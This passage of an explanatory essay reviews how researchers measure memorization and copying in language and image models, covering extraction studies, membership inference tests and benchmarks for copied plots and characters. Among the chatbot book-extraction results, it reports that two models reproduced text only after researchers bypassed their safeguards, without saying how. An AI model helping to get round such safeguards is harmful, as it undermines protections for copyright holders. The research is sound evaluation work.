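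So about a third of the candidates were memorized, but that fraction can't be applied to all of GPT-2's output, because nobody checked the other 598,200 samples. The experiment proved that memorization happens but didn't measure how common it is. Three years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. In both cases the researchers took whatever text came out, so we can learn little from the totals about any particular author's work.

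Early studies of image generators show that the amount of copying found depends heavily on how a copy is defined. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) counted an image as a copy if it contained an object that also appears in a training image, with at most minor changes. A new picture of a living room with one copied sofa would count. The study found clear copying by Stable Diffusion, but probably missed a lot because it searched only 12 million of the more than 2 billion training images. The researchers also trained small models on a collection of celebrity photographs. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 of the photographs produced full copies, while the closest matches from a model trained on the whole collection were very similar but not the same.

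Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted a generated picture as a copy only if it matched a whole training image almost pixel for pixel, so a new, recognizable portrait of Barack Obama didn't count. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each. From these 175 million pictures, and a similar attack on Google's Imagen, they found just over a hundred near-identical copies. That is well under 0.1% of the training images they tried, even though they had picked the ones most likely to be memorized.

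### Books in open-weight models

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random. The rest included works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, bestsellers and some obscure titles.

As in the census described earlier, they scored overlapping 50-token passages, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* alone has about 27,000 of them. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, and defined

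coverage = characters inside at least one extractable passage ÷ characters in the book

For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 were extractable, and coverage was under 2% for most of the 200 books. But coverage was 96.3% for the *Harry Potter* novel, nearly complete for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. Meta and J. K. Rowling could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that supports their side.

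Raising the required probability lowers coverage, because it excludes passages that take many attempts to extract. For the *Harry Potter* novel, three models that all trained on Books3 gave these results:

| Model | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

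The differences between models show that having a book in the training data doesn't settle how much of it a model will memorize. Size doesn't settle it either. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are about as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but their coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 3.9% and 5.8%. (Their developers haven't said whether they used Books3.)

Results also depend on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts (roughly 600 words). The higher figure is better evidence of what the weights contain than of what ordinary users could obtain.

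To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages they could extract from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Llama on novels published after its training. In one of these, no passage had a probability as high as 10^-15, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious, and the matched comparison described earlier can detect much more memorization.

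Cooper and colleagues supplied text from the book before every passage, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the whole book in one piece. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* came from a separate experiment, in which they gave the model the opening words and then built each later prompt from its own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading. Apart from the opening words and these headings, the prompts contained no text from the book that the model hadn't already produced. They call this an extreme case and don't suggest that most books could be extracted the same way.

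They also argue that the variation between books makes memorization claims a poor fit for class actions, whose members must all share a common injury. Llama memorized more of some books than others even among those by Coates. The argument seems right for claims that a model contains a copy of a book, but the variation wouldn't matter for a claim about downloading pirated books, because the developer downloaded all of them.

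### Books in commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each chatbot the opening sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more.

Chatbots rarely reproduce a long text perfectly, so the researchers needed a score that allows for small errors without counting stock phrases. They looked for runs of matching words in the same order as in the book, and joined runs separated by no more than two words. They discarded anything shorter than 20 words, joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and then discarded anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, excluding words in the gaps, divided by the number of words in the book.

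When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Gemini's longest near-verbatim passage had 9,070 matching words. The other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, reproduced text only when the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books in the main comparison extracted 10% or less of the book.

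These percentages are mostly the best results that Ahmed and colleagues got after trying different settings. They chose some of the settings for Gemini because its copyright filter was cutting off the output, so a casual user making a "direct request" might not have got the same 76.8%. They chose different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models. The results also don't show how often users receive such text, which the search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations tried to measure.

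The choice of books also raised the scores, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of them heavily. Even so, the models usually reproduced a tenth or less of a book. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue its opening. One novel is a weak control, but coincidence is a very poor explanation for near-verbatim stretches of more than 100 words, let alone 9,070.

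A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's score for George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words. The magazine in *Harper & Row* lost its case for copying about 300 words. A score of zero doesn't rule out copying either, because the score doesn't count non-literal copying. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output had the young knight Ser Waymar fighting the icy creatures that Martin calls the Others, as he does in the book.

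### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, a co-author of both book studies above, published a critique after actual and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper as evidence.

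The score behind the 85–90% works like this:

1. Divide the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and have GPT-4o summarize each in about half as many words, keeping events in order.
2. Give the model under test each summary, and ask it 100 times to write the full excerpt in the author's style.
3. Compare every output with the whole book and mark each run of at least five matching words, leaving out five-word runs that also appear in the prompt.
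4. Combine the marks from all the outputs. The score is the share of the book's words that have at least one mark.

Cooper first objects that five matching words are far too few. The usual minimum is about 37, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. If that phrase appears six times in the book and once in the thousands of outputs, all six places count as covered. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the score was between 20% and 51%, although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

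The prompts may also have revealed some of the text. Cooper invents a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide one night to go down to the marsh. If the book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", a model that had never seen the book could easily write them from the summary, and the score would count eight matching words. Removing five-word overlaps with the prompt wouldn't help, because the summary never uses five of those words in a row.

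The researchers could have measured how much these two problems inflate the score by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, but they didn't. They did run a control on *The Handmaid's Tale* with a version of GPT-4o that they expected to reveal little memorization. The score was 19.4%, which they described as near-zero extraction. Cooper points out that they can't treat 19.4% as almost nothing in a control while treating it as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

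The current version of the paper partly addresses this with a control. Liu and colleagues scored 30 of the books against outputs the models had written from summaries of unrelated books. The average score was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% when the summaries came from the right book. Chance matches could therefore account for nearly a third of the average score, but not most of it. But the control can't detect leakage, because the prompts contained nothing from the book being scored.

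To test for leakage, they checked whether summaries that shared more words with an excerpt led to longer matches, and they found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that leakage didn't produce the long matches, though Cooper had never suggested that it did. The result is much weaker evidence about the short matches, because the test used only the longest match for each excerpt.

The new version also shows how much of each score comes from long matches. In the larger of the two main experiments, which covered 51 books, 76.6% of the words counted as covered were in matches of only five to nine words. Just 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Multiplying that share by the average score gives a rough average for long matches alone:

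48.5% × 5.6% = 2.7%

The results for individual books are very different:

| Book and modified model | Counting matches of 5 words or more | Counting only matches of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Average for 51 books and three models | 48.5% | About 2.7% |

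The objections to short matches therefore greatly weaken the claim about books in general, but they don't weaken the finding that these models had memorized large parts of a few popular books. The longest matches within a single output were more than 460 words long. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine, and no summary half the length of an excerpt could supply hundreds of consecutive words of the original.

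Liu and colleagues also report that the three models' scores for each book are strongly correlated, and infer that the companies trained on much the same data. That may well be true, but all three models received the same summaries, so leakage and stock phrases would also tend to raise their scores on the same books. A comparison using only the long matches would be more convincing.

The two sides also disagree about market harm. Liu and colleagues ask why anyone would respect a paywall if an AI system will deliver the text. Cooper replies that these outputs are scattered fragments mixed with other text, and that a reader would need the book to put them in order. Cooper's answer seems right for this experiment, even for *Coraline*, but it would not apply to the experiment in which Llama produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* in order.

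### A checklist for extraction figures

Before relying on an extraction figure, a reader should try to find out:

1. How long did a match have to be? If the study counted matches of fewer than about 37 words, look for a separate figure for the longer ones.
2. What did the prompts contain? An opening line gives away very little of a book, whereas a summary of every page gives away names, events and some of the wording.
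3. Did the researchers run the same test on works that the model couldn't have seen? The control should include every step, so if the main test uses summaries, the control needs summaries of the unseen works.
4. How did they choose the works? Results for famous books show how bad memorization can get, and a random sample is better for estimating what is typical. Neither can replace testing the particular book in a lawsuit.
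5. How many attempts did they make, and did they report the average, the best result or everything combined? The scores in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* combine about a hundred times as much generated text as there is in each book.
6. How much did it cost? The Gemini run that produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter* cost about $2.44, less than most paperbacks. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cost at least $11,500, which is about $140 for each of the 81 books.

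## What membership inference can add

Extraction tests recovered almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* from Llama 3.1 70B, although the novel was in the model's training data. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a work was absent from the training data. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in that data. It relies on a much weaker signal than a recited passage, because training on a text usually makes a model at least slightly better at predicting it.

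*Loss* is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. The simplest test classifies a text as a member of the training set if its loss is low enough. This test can wrongly include a string of clichés, which has a low loss even if it wasn't in the training set, and can miss a list of random serial numbers that was, because its loss may still be high.

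### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, get around this by asking what the loss on the same item would have been with and without training on it. Their likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, works like this:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that some see the item and others don't.
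2. Record each reference model's loss on the item. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw it and another to the rest.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the item, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

likelihood ratio = p(loss | trained with the item) ÷ p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in models that saw the item and 2.3 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.05 in the target model is then about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the item as if it didn't. Whether the text is easy or hard to predict doesn't matter, since that affects the loss in both groups.

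Researchers often train 128 or 256 reference models for this, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a commercial language model. Tests that need less compute use the target model and at most one reference model. Some subtract the reference model's loss from the target's, and others divide the target's loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test called Min-K%, which needs no other model. They reasoned that unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, and that text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens that the model considered least likely:

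Min-K% = (1 ÷ E) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The sum covers only those tokens, and E is their number. With k set to 20, as Shi and colleagues recommend, the score for a 100-token passage leaves out the 80 tokens that are easiest to predict. A higher score suggests that the passage was in the training data.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tried the simple loss test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The test was right 60% of the time overall. But of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

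Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could support a claim about a particular person. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members that the test correctly identifies, at a very low false-positive rate such as 0.1%.

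These two rates determine how much a positive result should change anyone's mind:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

If a test catches 2% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 20. If there was a 50% chance that the item was in the training data, the odds go from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95%. If there was only a 1% chance, they go from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. The same result could therefore be good evidence about a novel from a pirated collection that the developer probably downloaded, but poor evidence about a web page chosen at random. A negative result would lower a 50% chance only to 49.5%, because the test misses 98% of members.

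Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found this problem when they tested LiRA on classifiers of images and shopping records. They limited members to at most 10% of the candidates and set the thresholds without the target model's training data. Under these conditions, the share of flagged items that were members often fell sharply from nearly 100%. At extremely low false-positive rates, repeating the attack with retrained models often flagged different items.

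### Tests that detected the date

Early results on language models looked promising. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on Wikipedia pages about events, with pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The average AUC was 0.72. (AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For GPT-3, they set a threshold by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT had memorized with 50 books first published in 2023, which gave an AUC of 0.88. They then applied this threshold to 100 books from Books3, and the test flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90% of them.

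However, old and new texts differ in many ways besides membership. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took both training text and unseen text from the Pile, a public training dataset whose creators had set some text aside for testing. They ran five membership tests on models with up to 12 billion weights, and no AUC was above 0.6 except on code from GitHub. But when they replaced the unseen Wikipedia text with articles from August 2023 or later, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

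The most convincing check is in *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the supposed members with older Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on. Neither group then contained any training data, but Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of 0.7, evidently because of the age of the text.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a test could outperform published attacks without using the model at all. On Shi and colleagues' Wikipedia pages, a program that looked only at which words appeared identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. On the book excerpts, its AUC was 0.91, against 0.88 for Min-K%. Shi and colleagues' book experiment is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-3 trained on those Books3 titles,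 though it may well have.

Even a gap of one month can matter. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's paper template. The matched controls for extraction from Wikipedia were also newer than the training passages, so the same objection applies in principle. The objection is less worrying for 50-token passages, because a difference in topics can easily shift the average loss a little but will hardly ever make a model reproduce 50 tokens exactly.

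### Strong tests on language models

Duan and colleagues suggested two reasons for the near-chance results. Language models are usually trained on each text about once, among billions of others, so it may leave little trace. Unseen text also overlaps heavily with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word runs in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the Pile. But the tests used little compute, and a stronger test might have done much better.

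Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights to run LiRA properly. LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC ranged from about 0.55 to just under 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size. After ten passes, the AUC for one model reached 0.80. Weak tests were therefore only part of the problem, at least for models this small.

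Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled experiment so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have published the order in which the model saw its data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The official model, which had seen the same data without the insertions, served as a reference. No outsider could get such a good reference for a commercial model.

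For documents that the model saw only once, the inserted document became more predictable than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. Training had clearly left a trace, but not one strong enough to identify individual documents. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the test detected only 3.8% of members. At those rates, 79% of flagged documents will be members if half of the candidates are members, but fewer than 1% will be if only 0.2% of the candidates are. A refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Min-K%, which uses no reference, had an AUC of 0.527.

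One reason for the poor results is that training on some documents also makes similar ones more predictable. Inserting scientific papers into the training data made other papers, which the model never saw, more predictable. This gain was almost twice what a paper gained from being inserted itself. The test works much better on repeated documents. With eight copies of a paper in the training data, it caught 79% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This figure is rough, since it comes from about 100 pairs, but it suggests that a widely copied work is much easier to detect than an obscure one. Short question-and-answer posts were also easier to detect if the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

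### Pooling many texts

An author usually wants to know whether a model trained on a whole book or a body of work, not on one paragraph. Dataset inference pools the evidence from many texts. Maini and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Collect the suspect texts and comparable texts that the model can't have seen, such as the author's unpublished drafts. Split each group in two.
2. Run many membership tests on the first half of each group.
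3. Fit a simple model that learns which of these tests help to separate the groups.
4. Apply it to the second halves, and use a statistical test to check whether the suspect texts score differently from the unseen ones.

With about 1,000 passages per dataset, the method correctly detected the training portion of every part of the Pile it was tested on, and it gave no false positives when comparing two sets of unseen text. The threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.1, was fairly lenient.

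Pooling works because random variation averages out while a consistent effect remains. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221 (in log-probability per token), with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so a single pair tells us little. The average over 13 pairs has a standard deviation of

0.0309 ÷ √13 = 0.0086

and the effect is now about 2.6 times the noise. Thirteen pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. With a more realistic reference, the published model from just before the last stage of training, it takes 87 pairs.

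Pooling can't remove a systematic difference between the groups, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific papers with question-and-answer posts, none of which the model had seen. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Comparing a novelist's published work with drafts might cause a milder version of this problem, since published prose has usually been edited. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a test that finds no difference is inconclusive, so such a result doesn't show that the developer left the texts out.

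### Guessing a missing name

Most of these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. *Speak, Memory* (2023) describes a test that needs only the chatbot's answers. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained only one name, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. Nothing in such a passage identifies the book, so knowing English should hardly help. A model that repeatedly supplies the right name has probably memorized parts of the book.

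This is good evidence that the model is familiar with a famous book, but it might have learned the passages from websites that quote the book. *OWL* (2025), which used the same test, reports high scores for well-known titles such as *Of Mice and Men* and scores near zero for less prominent works. A low score may therefore show only that a book is obscure. Cooper and colleagues also list *Speak, Memory* among studies whose matches are too short to prove memorization without controls. Novels published after the model's training could serve as controls here.

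### Membership as evidence of access

In a lawsuit over a model's output, membership plays much the same role as access for a human author. It shows that the model could have copied the work, but the owner must still show that the output is substantially similar. Membership proves more if the lawsuit is about training, because a developer has to copy a work to train on it. Even then, it doesn't settle fair use, as *Authors Guild v. Google* showed.

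Courts can often establish that a work was in the training data without statistics. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, point out that the ruling in *Bartz* relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, not on technical analysis of the model. They conclude that membership inference is too fragile to be the only evidence in a copyright dispute. That seems right for a single work, but a well-matched test of a whole collection might still help a copyright owner argue that a developer should have to disclose its training records.

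Membership inference tests are also sensitive to changes that matter little in copyright law. Duan and colleagues found that replacing a single token of a training text with a random one could make the tests classify the text as unseen, though the change would not make it a different work.

Valid evidence of extraction already implies that the work, or a near-duplicate of it, was in the training data. Membership inference is therefore most useful for works that nobody can extract, but a positive result doesn't show that the model could reproduce them. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

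## Measuring copied plots, characters and style

Tests for extraction and membership depend on an author's exact words, so they would miss a new story about Harry Potter with fresh dialogue and a different villain, although Rowling might have a good case against it. A court faced this problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), in which a playwright sued over a film that, like her comedy, showed a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai et al., 2024) quotes the court's reason for not limiting copyright to the literal text: "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

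The court added that people can describe any work in more and more general terms by leaving out more of its events, until only an idea remains, which nobody owns. Nichols lost because the film shared little with her play beyond the theme and some stock characters. Anyone who measures non-literal copying also has to decide where ideas end and expression begins, and there is no formula for doing so.

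### Filtration and the thickness of protection

Courts draw the line between ideas and expression partly by filtration, which means removing ideas, facts and stock elements (*scènes à faire*) before comparing two works. Suppose two novels each have an orphan who discovers he is a wizard, a school of magic and a wise old headmaster. A court might remove all of these. If both schools also have four houses and a talking hat that assigns pupils to them, the court would probably keep the houses and the hat in the comparison.

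Haviv and colleagues point out that courts apply the filter as of the date of the alleged infringement. An element can lose protection once everyone uses it, and a character can gain protection as its author develops it. A list of stock elements for automatic filtering would therefore need regular updating.

The more protected expression is left over, the thicker the protection. A standard product photograph of a bottle, like a news article, has thin protection, so another photographer may take a similar picture of the same bottle but may not duplicate the first. A novel's characters have thick protection, which can extend to other stories and media. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the Batmobile qualified as a character. The same similarity score could therefore be harmless for a product photograph but serious for a novel.

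US copyright law generally doesn't protect a style by itself. The Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes and methods, and a way of writing or painting is usually closer to these than to a particular work. Llama could legally imitate Richard Kadrey's hard-boiled style, but using his hero's name and history was riskier. Chen and colleagues write that copying an author's style can infringe, but the two cases they cite involved much more than style. One concerned a *Star Trek* parody that closely followed the pages of a Dr. Seuss book, and the other a *Star Trek* fan film that used the series' characters and settings.

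### Counting copied events and names

CopyBench was an early attempt to measure literal and non-literal copying side by side. For literal copying, Chen and colleagues gave models 200-word passages from 16 novels and checked whether they continued with nearly the same next 50 words. For non-literal copying, they used study-guide summaries of 118 novels:

1. GPT-4 listed about 20 main events from each summary, and the researchers also collected the characters' names.
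2. The model under test received the beginning of a story based on one of the events, with a request to write an original story.
3. A smaller language model checked the story for each event on the list, and a text search looked for characters' names that weren't in the prompt.
4. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contained more than three.

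| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with a filter against copied runs of words | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The third row is the most useful because it shows that the filter, from Ippolito and colleagues, removed 94% of the literal copying but had almost no effect on copied events and characters. Someone who looked only at matching words would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Training the model to follow instructions reduced all three kinds of copying, but in another model, Mixtral, the same kind of training increased copied events from 1.3% to 2.0%.

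These models are old, and the exact rates were not very precise. When people checked a sample of the results, they agreed with 93% of the character matches but only 68% of the event matches. If the program finds six copied events in a story, only about four are likely to be real, which is below the threshold. A first name alone also counts as a match, so a story might match a novel just because both have characters named Tom and Jack. Scoring each story against the events and names of an unrelated novel would show how often this happens. But chance matches can't easily explain why the larger Llama copied so much more than the smaller one on the same prompts.

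### Characters the prompt doesn't name

A search for names can't detect copied characters in pictures. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested image generators on 50 well-known characters and used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to decide whether each picture showed the intended character. Its decisions were 82.5% accurate. The image generator Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names, and about 48% when prompted with 60-word descriptions that left out the names. Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as the descriptions, and the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

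The short prompts are much better evidence of copying than the long ones. A 60-word description of Mario's moustache, red cap and overalls specifies most of his design, so a model that had never seen him might draw something similar. Detailed summaries caused the same problem in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. When the prompt is only two generic words, the cap and overalls must have come from the model. The most effective keywords often appeared alongside the character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned images, which suggests that the model learned the association from captions.

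He and colleagues also tested safeguards. Having a language model rewrite the prompt to avoid the character reduced the number of characters detected from 30 to 14. When the image generator was also told to avoid the character's name and ten associated keywords, the number fell to about four. Since the detector is wrong about one picture in six, small differences between counts this low mean very little. An evaluator also has to tell the detector which character to look for, and so can't use it to discover that a picture copies an obscure comic.

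### Measuring how generic a work is

Courts give thicker protection to more original work, so it would help to measure originality. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, propose comparing a work with what a generative model produces from a generic prompt. To assess Mickey Mouse, for example, they would generate many pictures of "a mouse" and find the average distance between Mickey and these pictures:

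originality of c, given prompt x = (1 ÷ n) × Σ d(c, yᵢ)

Here c is the work, the yᵢ are n samples generated from the prompt x, and d is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings. A picture scores low if it looks like most of the samples and high if it is unusual.

Chiba-Okabe and Su tried this with one picture of Mario and one of Winnie the Pooh. Both pictures were unusually far from the samples, especially when the prompt was as general as "a mustachioed character" or "a bear". The scores fell when the prompt described the whole costume, so an evaluator could lower the score by putting the protected details into the prompt.

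They also used the measure to make outputs more generic. Their system rewrites the prompt in 20 ways, generates a picture from each and keeps the one closest on average to the others. With characters' names as prompts, Playground v2.5 produced 39.3 of the 50 characters on average without safeguards, 6.7 with the safeguards from He and colleagues, and 3.3 with the new system. He and colleagues had counted only about 30 without safeguards, using the same image generator and kind of prompt, so these counts depend on details of the setup.

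The measure has a serious weakness, which Chiba-Okabe and Su recognize. If a model has learned a character so thoroughly that "Italian plumber" usually produces Mario, the measure will score Mario as generic, and choosing the most typical picture will select him. The score is therefore least reliable for the characters that a model is most likely to copy. A model trained without any pictures of Mario would provide a better baseline, but few evaluators have one. Unusual content also isn't always protected, because copyright doesn't cover facts, however surprising they are.

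### A language model as the judge

Some researchers ask a language model to read two texts and judge how similar they are, because the distance between two embeddings won't show whether two novels share a plot twist or only a genre. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes one such system, PSALM, which is based on EU copyright law. Six of its ten evaluators look for similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot structure, scene sequence and world-building. The other four look for reasons the similarity might be lawful: parody, pastiche, quotation and stock scenes.

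Each evaluator divides its question into five or six smaller ones. For characters, the judge model (here GPT-5-nano) separately compares distinctive traits, development, relationships, background, behaviour and role in the story. It rates each comparison in one of five bands, from "clearly different" to "near-identical". The judge model then receives all these ratings in a final prompt, with a weight for each, and gives an overall verdict, which PSALM converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Distinctive traits have a high weight and roles a low one, because many stories share a role such as "mentor".

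The weights are only instructions to the judge model, which chooses the verdict itself instead of calculating an average. Scharrenberg and Sun based them on their own reading of the law and literary theory, and they concede that legal reasoning often doesn't work by weighing. Under EU law, a parody has to evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery. A text that does the first two very well but isn't funny or mocking is not a parody, yet it could still get a fairly high score from a weighted verdict.

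PSALM also keeps the stock material that courts filter out before comparing plots, and reports how much the texts rely on it as a separate score. Two formulaic detective stories could therefore score high for both plot similarity and stock scenes, and somebody would still have to work out how much similarity remained without the stock material.

### The Dutch literature experiment

Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, using works published before 1900 by eleven Dutch authors. They had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English, then made about 500 pairs, each containing a request for a scene and the matching passage. They trained the model on these pairs, then applied unlearning, further training meant to remove the influence of chosen material, to about 130 of them. The scores below are for those 130 pairs, with English first and Dutch second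 where the languages are reported separately.

| What the scores measure | Before training on the pairs | After training | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Parody, pastiche, quotation and stock scenes | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.24–0.28 |

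Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that training led the model to appropriate style and plot well beyond verbatim memorization. The middle column is weak evidence for this, because at least 90% of those outputs were exact copies of the source passage and so had the same style, characters and plot. The outputs after unlearning are a much better test, since none contained an exact copy.

To interpret those outputs, we need the scores from before the training. The English model already scored about 0.2 for style and content, perhaps because Victorian-sounding stories resemble each other, or because Llama had seen some of these famous works in its original training. After unlearning, its scores were 0.02 to 0.13 higher than before the training. An increase of 0.1 would result if one output in three moved from "clearly different" to "somewhat different". The Dutch scores rose by at least 0.15, which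 is better evidence that some influence remained.

The prompts complicate even this comparison because they mention characters, settings or events from the source, which could make any model's answer more similar to it. Scharrenberg and Sun also describe the prompts inconsistently. In one place they write that the original model gets abstract scenarios while the later versions get the training questions, but in an appendix they report comparisons on identical prompts. If the prompts did differ, that could account for some of the increase.

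Scharrenberg and Sun also used a statistical test to check whether unlearning had returned the model to its original state, and report that it had not. But the test appears to use the wrong baseline. It lists the original English model's plot score as 0.98, although that model's average for all the content measures was 0.27 on the same material. The 0.98 looks like the score of the model after training. The test also used the passages that unlearning was not meant to affect.

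Their most convincing evidence is that, after unlearning, the judge model still rated some individual outputs "very similar" or "near-identical" to the source, especially in characters and world-building. A low average wouldn't help a developer much if one of those outputs infringed. It would be worth having people read these outputs to check the ratings.

### What counts as pastiche

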